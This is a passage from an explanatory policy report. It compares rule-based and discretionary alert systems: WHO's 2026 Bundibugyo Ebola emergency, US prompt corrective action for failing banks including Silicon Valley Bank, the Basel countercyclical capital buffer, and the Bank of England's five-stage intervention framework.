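The two days in the last row exclude the time before anyone recognised the outbreak, which no rule about declarations could have shortened. A WHO officer thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier, Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO* from the briefing. Fighting had driven health workers from their posts, and the first symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. The usual test in the region was designed for the Zaire species of Ebola virus and missed Bundibugyo, the species in this outbreak. A patient with Ebola could therefore test negative, a misleading result like the false gauge reading at Fukushima. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa for a test that could detect Bundibugyo.

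Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said WHO had been "a little late". Tedros answered that WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. By then the United States had left WHO and, according to Anderson, barred Congolese and Ugandan citizens from entering. In its declaration, WHO had advised against any such restriction.

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets out the temporary recommendations of 22 May. They divide countries into three groups by risk, so the response was graded even though only one level of alarm applied. The Congo and Uganda were to follow up every contact of a patient for 21 days, screen travellers leaving the country and consider postponing large gatherings. Uganda had already put off its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. Neighbouring countries were to prepare laboratories and investigate any suspected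 case within 24 hours. For the rest of the world, where WHO rated the risk as low, most of the advice concerned travellers and the information they should receive.

### The outbreak to November 2026

Uganda stopped the spread, with no new cases after 16 July, but the outbreak kept growing rapidly in the Congo. When the committee met again on 18 August, it described this growth as "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros again decided that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

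WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that by the third meeting, on 17 November, the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in eight provinces. Of the 720 deaths recorded in the previous three weeks, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late. Kenya had reported nine cases linked to one imported infection and Nigeria had reported one imported case, but neither had reported new cases since early November. On 18 November, Tedros kept the PHEIC in force. A week later the Congo's case total had passed 12,000, more than three times that of the 2018–20 outbreak.

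WHO's fastest declaration came before the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. This is some evidence that a fast declaration alone is not enough, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened with a slower one. The virus had already been spreading for perhaps two months, no vaccine was available, and Tribune Online reports that WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the Congo since May. Uganda's success under the same declaration suggests that local conditions mattered more than the declaration's date.

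The outbreak also exposed a gap in the new scale. The Congo's health system was under severe strain, but to qualify as a pandemic emergency, a disease must be spreading widely and straining health systems in several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. An epidemic that devastates one country and causes a few cases elsewhere can remain a PHEIC however large it grows. This outbreak had ten confirmed cases in May and had killed thousands of people by November, but its legal status was the same.

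## Capital triggers for failing banks in the United States

American bank supervisors once had wide discretion over failing banks, much as WHO's director-general can decline to declare an emergency even after thousands of cases. In 1991 Congress took away much of that discretion with prompt corrective action (PCA), a law with rule-based triggers that require supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital ratios fall. Hundreds of banks have since crossed PCA's thresholds, so there is far more evidence about how it works than about how nuclear and pandemic alert systems work.

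A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its loans and bonds at the values in its accounts and repaid everyone it owes, mainly depositors. Losses come out of capital first. If they exceed it, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor from a fund that banks pay into. A supervisor who lets a weak bank stay open therefore risks the fund's money.

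### Why Congress limited discretion

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, examined how supervisors had used their discretion. GAO took a random sample of 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised these banks. In 38 cases the supervisor could have taken stronger action, and GAO judged that it should have in 37 of them.

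Supervisors usually knew about the trouble. At least a year earlier, examiners had reported serious earnings problems at 71% of the banks and serious problems with loans or other assets at 61%. But supervisors preferred to work with cooperative managers and did not want to frighten off new investors. In 14 of the 38 cases, they held back partly because the bank had recently raised capital or expected to. Nationwide, formal enforcement actions fell from 814 in 1986 to 411 in 1989, although bank failures remained high.

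At one bank in the sample, examiners found aggressive lending and speculative property ventures in October 1987. Its capital was still above 13% and it had replaced its president, so the supervisor settled for a resolution by the bank's board. Eleven months later capital had fallen to 5.84%, while assets had grown by more than half. The supervisor began a formal order, the bank contested it, and they compromised on an informal agreement that included raising about $4 million. The bank raised only slightly more than half of that. By January 1990 its capital was down to 4.83%.

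Banks did better where supervisors had acted forcefully. Supervisors had taken the strongest action available at 15 of the 22 banks that restored their capital and fixed the underlying problem, and had held back at 14 of the 20 that did neither. GAO acknowledged that this did not prove that forceful action caused the better results. Supervisors may, for example, have held back most often at the banks that were hardest to save.

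GAO proposed "tripwires" that would oblige supervisors to respond more severely as a bank's condition worsened, unless they documented a reason not to. Some would have been based on loans, earnings and management, because capital was a lagging indicator. It fell only after poor lending had produced bad loans and those loans had used up earnings. The agencies objected that some of these factors, particularly the quality of management, were hard to measure.

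Congress wrote binding capital triggers into the 1991 law. It also told the agencies to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, but dropped that requirement in 1994. That left capital, a late sign of a bank's trouble, as the only binding trigger.

### The five categories

PCA sorts banks into five capital categories. The ratios below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the federal rule for national banks, as of July 2026.

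| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
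| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with all its assets. The other three ratios give risky assets more weight than safe ones, and differ in what they count as capital. Common equity is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, while total capital also includes some long-term debt. A bank must pass all four tests to be adequately capitalised, and is otherwise undercapitalised. The largest banks face a further leverage test.

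govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the text of the statute, sets out what follows. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Once a bank is undercapitalised, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on the plan. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts it, the bank may not grow, and it needs permission to open branches or enter new lines of business. The supervisor may add any of the measures for the next category down.

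The supervisor must take at least one measure from a list when a bank is significantly undercapitalised, or when an undercapitalised bank fails to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out. The supervisor can make the bank sell shares or merge, limit the interest it pays on deposits, order it to shrink or to stop a risky activity, or dismiss directors and senior executives.

A critically undercapitalised bank generally has to close within 90 days. The supervisor can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and both document why that action would better limit the deposit insurance fund's long-term losses.

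Supervisors keep some discretion to act earlier. After giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, they can treat a bank as one category lower if it is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. They are not required to use this power, and they cannot use it to place a bank in the lowest category.

### A bank that loses money in stages

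Suppose a bank has assets of 100, owes depositors 94 and has equity of 6. All the equity counts as capital for the leverage ratio, and the bank's other ratios stay high enough not to affect its category. Each loss reduces assets and equity by the same amount.

| Stage | Assets | Equity | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| Loses 1.5 | 98.5 | 4.5 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
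| Loses 1 more | 97.5 | 3.5 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| Loses 1 more | 96.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| Loses 0.6 more | 95.9 | 1.9 | 1.98% | Critically undercapitalised |

Losses of only 4.1% of the original assets take this bank from the top category to the bottom. If it reported them all in one quarter, it would skip the three categories in between.

If the bank's assets are worth their stated value, the insurance fund should lose nothing, because the bank closes while its assets still exceed its deposits by 1.9. But if buyers would pay only 68 for the assets, depositors would be short by 26, or about 27% of the bank's stated assets, which turned out to be a typical loss.

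### The test after 2007

Few banks failed in the decade before the financial crisis, so prompt corrective action (PCA) had hardly been tested. More than 300 banks then failed between 2007 and early 2011, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had been absorbed or wound up at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. The remaining 30 were open, no longer undercapitalised and not on the problem list.

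All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without first entering PCA. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This comparison is limited evidence against PCA. It includes only 25 banks on one side and leaves out any that PCA saved. It also cannot measure how much the banks would have lost without the law, because the threat of PCA may lead all banks to hold more capital. Still, the law failed to meet its goal of preventing losses at the great majority of failed banks.

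Many banks lost capital too fast for a gradual response. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first entered prompt corrective action (PCA). Nearly half failed within two quarters of falling below the threshold. Supervisors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that PCA was not designed for such a steep downturn.

Supervisors had often identified troubled banks before they failed, as in the 1980s. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But supervisors often acted much later. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% among later failures, so supervisors acted faster as the crisis went on.

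The agencies defended PCA mainly as a way to close banks. State officials, who often face heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, could point to a federal rule that required closure. The 90-day period gave the FDIC time to show a bank's books to possible buyers, and FDIC officials said this brought higher bids. The supervisors also valued PCA as a backstop when a bank contested other orders.

This defence is fairly persuasive. Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, further delay may mainly benefit its owners, who have little left to lose and may gamble on a recovery. A late indicator can still be good enough for deciding when to close a bank, but it is much less useful for deciding when to make a bank change how it operates. The poor recovery rate suggests that PCA seldom forced such changes in time.

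One industry group complained that PCA makes downturns worse by forcing banks to rebuild capital when they most need to draw on it. Capital buffers for the whole banking system are meant to ease this problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the funds that invested in them. Its assets grew 198% from 2019 to 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of it into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the market value of those bonds fell. Most deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

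On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised under the prompt corrective action rules until the run, so the rules did not require its supervisors to act. At the end of 2022 its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A bank needs only 6.5% on that measure to qualify for the top category.

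Much of this resulted from how Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) accounted for its bonds. SVB said it would hold most of them until they matured, so it did not have to deduct those bonds' fall in value from its capital. Its parent company publicly disclosed about $15 billion of these losses at the end of 2022, against equity of about $16 billion, but the prompt corrective action (PCA) ratios did not include them. Deducting the losses in full would have left the parent company's equity at less than 1% of its assets.

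The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, also received warnings from its own examiners. They recorded problems as "matters requiring attention" or, if more urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention".

| Year | Matters requiring attention | Matters requiring immediate attention | Of both, about liquidity or risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
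| 2020 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023, to March | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signs at SVB were mixed. In 2020 examiners found that stress tests showed ample liquidity, meaning enough cash and assets the bank could quickly sell, though the tests provided little information about a crisis lasting 30 days or less. In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in SVB's stress testing, its limits on liquidity risk and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. SVB also failed its own liquidity stress tests.

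The examiners told SVB clearly what to fix but did not force it to act. GAO reviewed 16 of their written concerns, and all 16 stated the action the bank needed to take. The examiners started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when SVB failed eight months later. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB had three times as many supervisory concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group.

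The Federal Reserve's procedures gave examiners ten factors to weigh when deciding whether to escalate. One was the number of open concerns, but the procedures set no threshold for it. Officials said this let examiners tailor their response to each bank. It also meant that an examiner could keep waiting without breaking a rule, unlike a nuclear shift manager who misses the 15-minute limit.

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. It was also well capitalised, and some of the FDIC's recommendations about its liquidity had been unresolved since 2018. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against the bank the day before it closed. In March 2023 the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost $22.5 billion, including $20 billion for SVB. By then the government had guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit.

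### Triggers not based on capital

In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on indicators other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentration in one kind of asset, or poor management. It had made similar proposals in 1991 and 2011.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from GAO's 2011 study of bank failures. GAO built a statistical model from earnings, bad loans, liquid assets, unstable funding and capital. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering PCA's capital thresholds, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

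A trigger at 20% would still produce many false alarms, since four in five banks with that risk would survive the year. As with the flood boards, this may be acceptable. If early action could avert all of a typical loss of 27.7% of assets, it would be worth taking at a 20% risk as long as it cost less than about 5.5% of assets. In practice it would avert only part of the loss, so the acceptable cost would be lower. Ordering a bank to write a credible plan for raising cash would easily be worth the cost, but ordering it to sell a third of its loans might not be.

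FDIC officials cautioned that the indicators that mattered in the last crisis may not matter in the next. SVB's failure supports this concern. In the 1991 study, examiners blamed serious liquidity problems for low capital at only nine of the 72 banks. Most experts whom GAO surveyed in 2011 wanted a trigger based on asset quality, but SVB's bonds were mostly government-backed and its borrowers were not defaulting in large numbers. The 2011 model treated a large holding of bonds as a sign of safety, because a bank can usually sell them quickly, so a trigger based on that model might well have missed SVB.

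Publicity is also a risk, because supervisors disclose formal enforcement actions, and an announcement that a bank had failed a liquidity test could start the run that the test was meant to prevent. Keeping the trigger confidential would avoid this, but outsiders could not check whether supervisors had acted. FDIC officials also worried that the public would see some triggers as restrictions on lending.

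Another option is to keep capital as the indicator but measure it at market values. The Federal Reserve told GAO in 2011 that changing the accounting rules for capital was promising. Using market values would have exposed SVB's losses, but it would also make the capital of sound banks rise and fall with interest rates. Raising the thresholds alone would not have helped. SVB comfortably met the higher tier 1 thresholds and the common equity test that regulators introduced after the financial crisis.

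The FDIC has tried a trigger based on time. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement when a bank has not corrected a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle, and explain in writing if they decide against it. Under this rule, they would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. In 2024, officials said they planned to make escalation the expected response. A time-based trigger seems the most promising approach because it can cover any problem examiners find, without anyone having to predict the cause of the next crisis. Its weakness is that examiners who want to avoid a confrontation can write a milder finding.

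The case for some binding rule is strong, since supervisors hesitated in the 1980s, before 2009 and with Silicon Valley Bank. But most attempts to add one have stalled. After the Government Accountability Office's 2011 report, the banking agencies set up a working group, which decided not to recommend new triggers to Congress. The Federal Reserve proposed an early-intervention rule for large bank holding companies in 2012, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required, but never completed it. In Britain, supervisors instead escalate on their own judgment.

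The online record for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) shows that Congress had not acted on the proposal by February 2026. The Federal Reserve agreed in 2024 that clearer escalation procedures might help. On 7 August 2026, almost three and a half years after SVB failed, its staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures.

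## The countercyclical capital buffer and guided discretion

Prompt corrective action deals with one bank at a time, after it has lost money. But when many banks lose money together and each cuts its lending to protect its capital ratio, businesses that depend on loans fail and the banks lose more. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is meant to prevent this. Regulators require all banks to hold extra capital while credit is growing fast and lower the requirement when stress comes, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

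The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, created the buffer after the 2007–09 financial crisis. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes any slowing of the boom as a side benefit. The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

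Because of the notice period, officials need an indicator that moves years before a crisis.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The committee chose a measure of how far borrowing has risen above its usual level relative to the economy:

ratio = credit / GDP × 100

gap = ratio − trend

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial businesses, including bonds and loans from lenders other than banks. The definition is this broad because banks can suffer from a credit boom even when others financed it.

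The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If y is the ratio in each quarter t and τ is the trend, the filter finds the trend that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. A higher λ therefore gives a stiffer line. Business-cycle economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, according to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a 2014 defence of the measure by Drehmann and Tsatsaronis from the Bank for International Settlements. Since λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, this gives 1,600 × 4⁴, or roughly the 400,000 the committee uses.

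The filter is one-sided, which means that officials recalculate the trend each quarter from the data available at the time.

### From the gap to a buffer

The Basel guide converts the gap into a suggested buffer. At a gap of 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero. At 10 or more, it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Between those points it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

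A gap of 6 is halfway between the thresholds and gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

The committee's figures for the UK show how the guide would have worked before and during the financial crisis.

| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
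| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.50% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.50% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.50% |

The guide would have reached its maximum in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, banks would have had to hold the full buffer by the third quarter of 2007, when depositors queued outside the mortgage lender Northern Rock to withdraw their money. That would have been barely in time, even ignoring the delay in publishing the data.

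The last row shows why officials cannot use the gap to decide when to release the buffer. Although the gap is a leading indicator of a crisis, it lags the crisis's end. It was still growing in early 2009, after the government had rescued several banks.

### Comply or explain

The Basel Committee considered a strict rule and rejected it. *Crisis Aftermath*, a collection of papers on financial regulation, quotes the Committee as saying that a rule would require confidence that the indicators would never give false signals, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible".

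The committee chose guided discretion instead. National authorities must calculate the gap and publish it regularly, but they may set a different buffer if they publicly explain why, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". The committee suggests they also look at asset prices, banks' borrowing costs, surveys of credit conditions, economic growth and whether borrowers are keeping up with their payments. For example, if the gap has widened only because GDP has fallen, authorities may have good reason to disregard it.

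Comply or explain gives outsiders a number to compare with the decision, which they lacked for the American colour-coded terror alert. But it puts little pressure on officials, because the committee says the guide need not play a dominant role and gives nobody the job of judging the explanations. The euro area has a stronger check, because the European Central Bank can propose a higher rate than the national authority has set.

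Some authorities have written more detailed guides. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a Norwegian central bank study of 33 countries and territories, describes one in Hong Kong that combines the credit gap with a similar gap for property prices relative to rents. A second calculation sets a ceiling based on signs of stress in interbank lending and loan quality. The guide is the lower of the two results, so it falls when stress appears, even if the credit gap is still wide. Hungary's rules for lowering the buffer gradually require, among other things, that credit growth has fallen for three quarters in a row and that an index of financial stress has stayed below its threshold for three months.

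### How well the gap warned of past crises

The 2010 guidance lists the gap before 24 banking crises. The gap averaged above 2 in the third year before each of the nine crises that the committee classed as very severe, which was early enough for banks to build up capital. The same was true of seven of the nine other crises with mainly domestic causes, but of only two of the six that arose from exposure to other countries.

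| Crisis | Average gap, third year before | Average gap, year before |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2008 | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Sweden, 1991 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| Japan, 1992 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| UK, 2007 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −11.2 |
| Japan, 2008 | −9.6 | −6.3 |

The misses are easy to explain. German banks lost heavily on American mortgage investments, and a measure of borrowing in Germany could not have detected that.

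This record somewhat overstates the guide's accuracy, because the committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly to fit these same crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis ran a broader test that does not depend on any one threshold. They compared six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, scoring each on how well it balanced missed crises against false alarms. A score of 0.5 was no better than a coin toss, and 1 was a perfect score for an indicator that rises before crises. The credit gap was the best single indicator two to five years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the best was the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing their debts.

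Combinations of indicators did better still, but the committee wanted a measure every country could calculate and explain. The gap also did less well in emerging economies, though the sample there included at most ten crises.

False alarms are harder to count because a boom may end badly much later, or cause damage short of a crisis. In the late 1990s the guide would have suggested a buffer in Germany. No full crisis followed, but German banks came under severe strain a few years later. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came only in 2008. The committee's figures show the Dutch gap still averaging about 13 in the third year before that crisis. The two calculations probably used different measures of credit, which suggests that the signal can depend heavily on the choice of data.

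### A trend that follows the boom

The main technical criticism is that the trend rises during a boom because the filter treats part of the boom as normal. In the UK, the trend rose by about 25 points between 2004 and early 2009. In early 2007, a credit-to-GDP ratio of 143.6 gave a gap of 10.3, enough for the maximum buffer. Against the early 2009 trend, the same ratio would have been almost four points below trend. After a long boom, the gap can therefore stay negative for years while debts remain high.

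Critics also point out that later data can considerably change the estimated trend for a given quarter, so officials may act on a gap that looks different in hindsight.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis answer the second criticism well. They recalculated the gap with a filter that could use later data, and this version predicted crises no better, except less than a year ahead, which is too late to build a buffer. Their reply to the first criticism is weaker. They accept that a long boom eventually narrows the gap without removing the danger, and say that officials should use judgment and other indicators. This is reasonable advice, but it makes comply or explain least useful in the years after a bust, when nearly everyone has grounds to depart from the guide.

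They also warn officials against dismissing the gap because it once gave a false signal in their own country. Most countries have had no more than two banking crises in the data, too few to show that an indicator does not work there. The indicator could also look worse because officials used it successfully, since responding to a wide gap and preventing a crisis weakens the statistical link between gaps and crises.

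### What countries did with the guide

By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 countries and territories that Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer studied had announced a buffer above zero. Few had followed the guide closely. Seven, including Ireland, Denmark and the UK, set a positive rate despite large negative gaps. France, Germany, Sweden, Hong Kong and the Czech Republic set rates below the guide at times. Finland set no buffer, although its gap also implied one.

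The United States never raised its rate either. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016) set out how the Board would use the buffer for the largest banks, and the Board treats zero as the right rate when risks are within or near their normal range. Rocha's *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer* reported that, as other countries began to use their buffers, American experts disagreed about whether the Fed's stress tests already served the same purpose. In March 2019 the Board voted four to one to keep the rate at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting.

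The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee twice cancelled planned increases in Britain's buffer. In March 2016 it announced a rate of 0.5%, to take effect a year later, but it cancelled the increase in July after the vote to leave the European Union. The recession that many forecasters expected did not come, and the committee announced the same 0.5% again in June 2017. The rate later reached 1% and was due to rise to 2% in December 2020. On 11 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the committee cut the rate to zero and cancelled the increase. The Bank estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

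Every country in the Norwegian study with a positive buffer except Luxembourg lowered it that spring, though Norway, Hong Kong and several others with high rates kept part of theirs. The 18 countries that had never set a buffer had nothing to release. Some authorities also restricted dividends or advised against them, so that banks would not pay the released capital to shareholders.

Governments were also guaranteeing loans and paying wages at the time, so it is hard to tell how much lending the buffer releases preserved. The releases did show that officials could lower the buffer requirement quickly. Banks and borrowers welcome that in a crisis, but raising the requirement in a boom has almost no supporters.

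### Bias towards inaction

Raising the buffer imposes costs immediately. The benefit, a milder crisis than would otherwise have occurred, comes later, if at all, and is hard to verify. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, use the term "policy inertia" for officials' reduced willingness to act early when future risks are uncertain.

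By 2019, 14 of the 55 countries with a working framework had used the countercyclical capital buffer. The probability of using it was around 45% to 50% where a finance ministry or a committee of several agencies set the rate, or where such a committee had a formal advisory role. This was about three times the probability where an existing bank regulator decided. Countries whose committees had legal standing, a voting process and real powers were also about three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest committees. Countries with four or more agencies on the committee were less likely to use it than those where a single agency was responsible.

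The higher figure for finance ministries is surprising, because people often argue that independent regulators are better placed than politicians to take unpopular precautions. Edge and Liang suggest that a body new to setting bank capital has to build a process for assessing risks to the whole system, while a bank regulator is used to assessing individual banks. The evidence is thin, since finance ministries or governments set the rate in only four countries and committees in two. Countries that suffered badly in 2008 may also have been keener to build strong institutions and to use the buffer, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. They did not judge whether the countries that acted were right to do so.

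In the version published two years later, Edge and Liang (2022) found that credit growth strongly affected the chance of an increase in the buffer, but that the credit-to-GDP gap had no significant effect. Officials were apparently responding to credit growth but not to the gap, which was supposed to guide their decisions.

When a country raises its buffer, foreign regulators must apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending there. This removes one excuse for inaction, because domestic banks cannot complain that foreign competitors have escaped the rule. A buffer aimed at a single sector, such as housing, may also be easier to introduce. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), suggests that such a buffer could reduce "inaction bias".

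### Some buffer in ordinary times

A more direct remedy is a positive neutral rate, under which banks hold some countercyclical capital even when risks are neither low nor high. Officials can still add to the buffer in a boom and release it in a crisis, but banks can start building it before officials recognise a danger. Some researchers have proposed copying Basel's buffers for AI.

The UK was the first to adopt such a rate, at about 1%, and raised it to about 2% in December 2019. Lithuania and the Czech Republic also adopted one before the pandemic. Ireland, Denmark and Norway had a similar policy of acting early in the cycle, but officials there first had to judge that risks might be building.

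The pandemic strengthened the argument because the shock had nothing to do with a credit boom. The Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* describes the buffer as a tool introduced to address risks from financial cycles, but both British reversals were responses to other events. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* cites some evidence that banks with more capital above their requirements lent more. Banks may hesitate to use a buffer that is still in force because doing so limits their dividends, but releasing the buffer removes that restriction.

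The drawback is that banks bear the cost even in long periods when nothing goes wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the extra capital reduces lending in normal years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%, though better-capitalised banks probably benefit the economy in the long run. If those estimates are roughly right, a neutral rate of 1% or 2% seems a cheap precaution against officials failing to act in time. Officials must still rebuild the buffer after each release, when banks will again have reasons to ask for delay.

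According to the Basel Committee (2024), a growing number of countries had adopted a positive neutral rate by November 2024. The committee's 2026 guidance permits but does not require such a rate, and keeps the credit gap as the common starting point for decisions. The Bank of England held its buffer at 2% throughout 2025. Spain's first positive rate, 0.5%, took effect in October 2025, when the US rate was still zero.

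## The Bank of England's five-stage ladder for troubled firms

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Under its Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF), it gives every firm one of five alert levels according to how close the firm seems to failing. Supervisors set the level by judgment and do not normally disclose it to the public or even to the firm. Under American prompt corrective action, by contrast, a bank can work out its own category from published capital ratios.

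According to Toronto Centre's *Turning Risk Assessments Into Supervisory Actions*, many financial supervisors use "stages of intervention" that link a firm's risk level to the type of action it may need.

### From low risk to resolution

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) planned its framework before opening in April 2013. CMS Law-Now's *The Prudential Regulation Authority’s Approach to Banking Supervision* (2012) describes the aim as responding promptly to emerging risks and supervising a firm more closely as it moved up the stages. The table follows the version for banks in Prudential Regulation Authority (2023).

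| Stage | Risk to the firm's viability | What supervisors may ask of the firm | Preparation for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Normal supervision | Routine planning |
| 2 | Moderate, with weaknesses in its finances, risk management or governance | Extra reporting, repairs over a set period, an updated recovery plan | More contingency planning, and perhaps a check on the records needed to repay depositors |
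| 3 | The firm is at risk unless it acts | New managers or directors, limits on dividends, bonuses or growth, more capital or liquidity | More intensive contingency planning |
| 4 | Imminent, though the firm may still recover | Larger measures on a timetable, including completing any sale of assets or of the firm itself | Confirmation that everything is ready for resolution |
| 5 | The firm is in resolution or winding up | None | Use of resolution powers, repayment or transfer of deposits |

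A recovery plan is the firm's own plan for surviving heavy losses. Resolution is the process the Bank of England uses when a firm fails and ordinary insolvency would do too much damage. The Bank may sell the firm to a competitor, for example, or make investors absorb the losses. In March 2023 it sold Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC for £1.

While supervisors press a firm to recover, the Bank's resolution staff prepare for its failure. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Detailed Assessment of Observance on the Basel Core Principles* (2016), part of a periodic review of Britain's financial system, they put firms at stages 3 and 4 on a watch list and look for obstacles to resolution. At stage 4 they start working on solutions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) does not try to prevent every failure. It prefers smaller firms to close while they can still repay everyone.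 Its *Non-systemic UK banks* lists such a "solvent exit" among the plans the PRA expects new and growing banks to prepare.

When supervisors raise a firm's stage, they have to reconsider how they supervise it, but they need not impose any particular restriction. The PRA says that it will require a firm at stage 2 to correct its weaknesses. At stage 3, where the danger is greater, it says only that it "may" take each measure. The IMF refers to steps that supervisors "must take" as a firm deteriorates, whereas the PRA's own heading is "possible supervisory actions".

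Resolution has stricter conditions. The PRA must first find that the firm is failing to meet the minimum conditions for its licence, or is likely to. The Bank's resolution staff must then find that nothing else is reasonably likely to rescue the firm. To use the strongest powers, such as a forced sale, the Bank must also show that using them is necessary in the public interest.

### How supervisors choose a stage

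Supervisors consider seven things: the economic and market environment, the firm's business, its management and governance, its risk controls, its capital, its liquidity and its ability to keep operating through disruptions. The published framework has no formula for combining them, so a bank with plenty of capital could still move to stage 2 or 3 because depositors might withdraw their money quickly.

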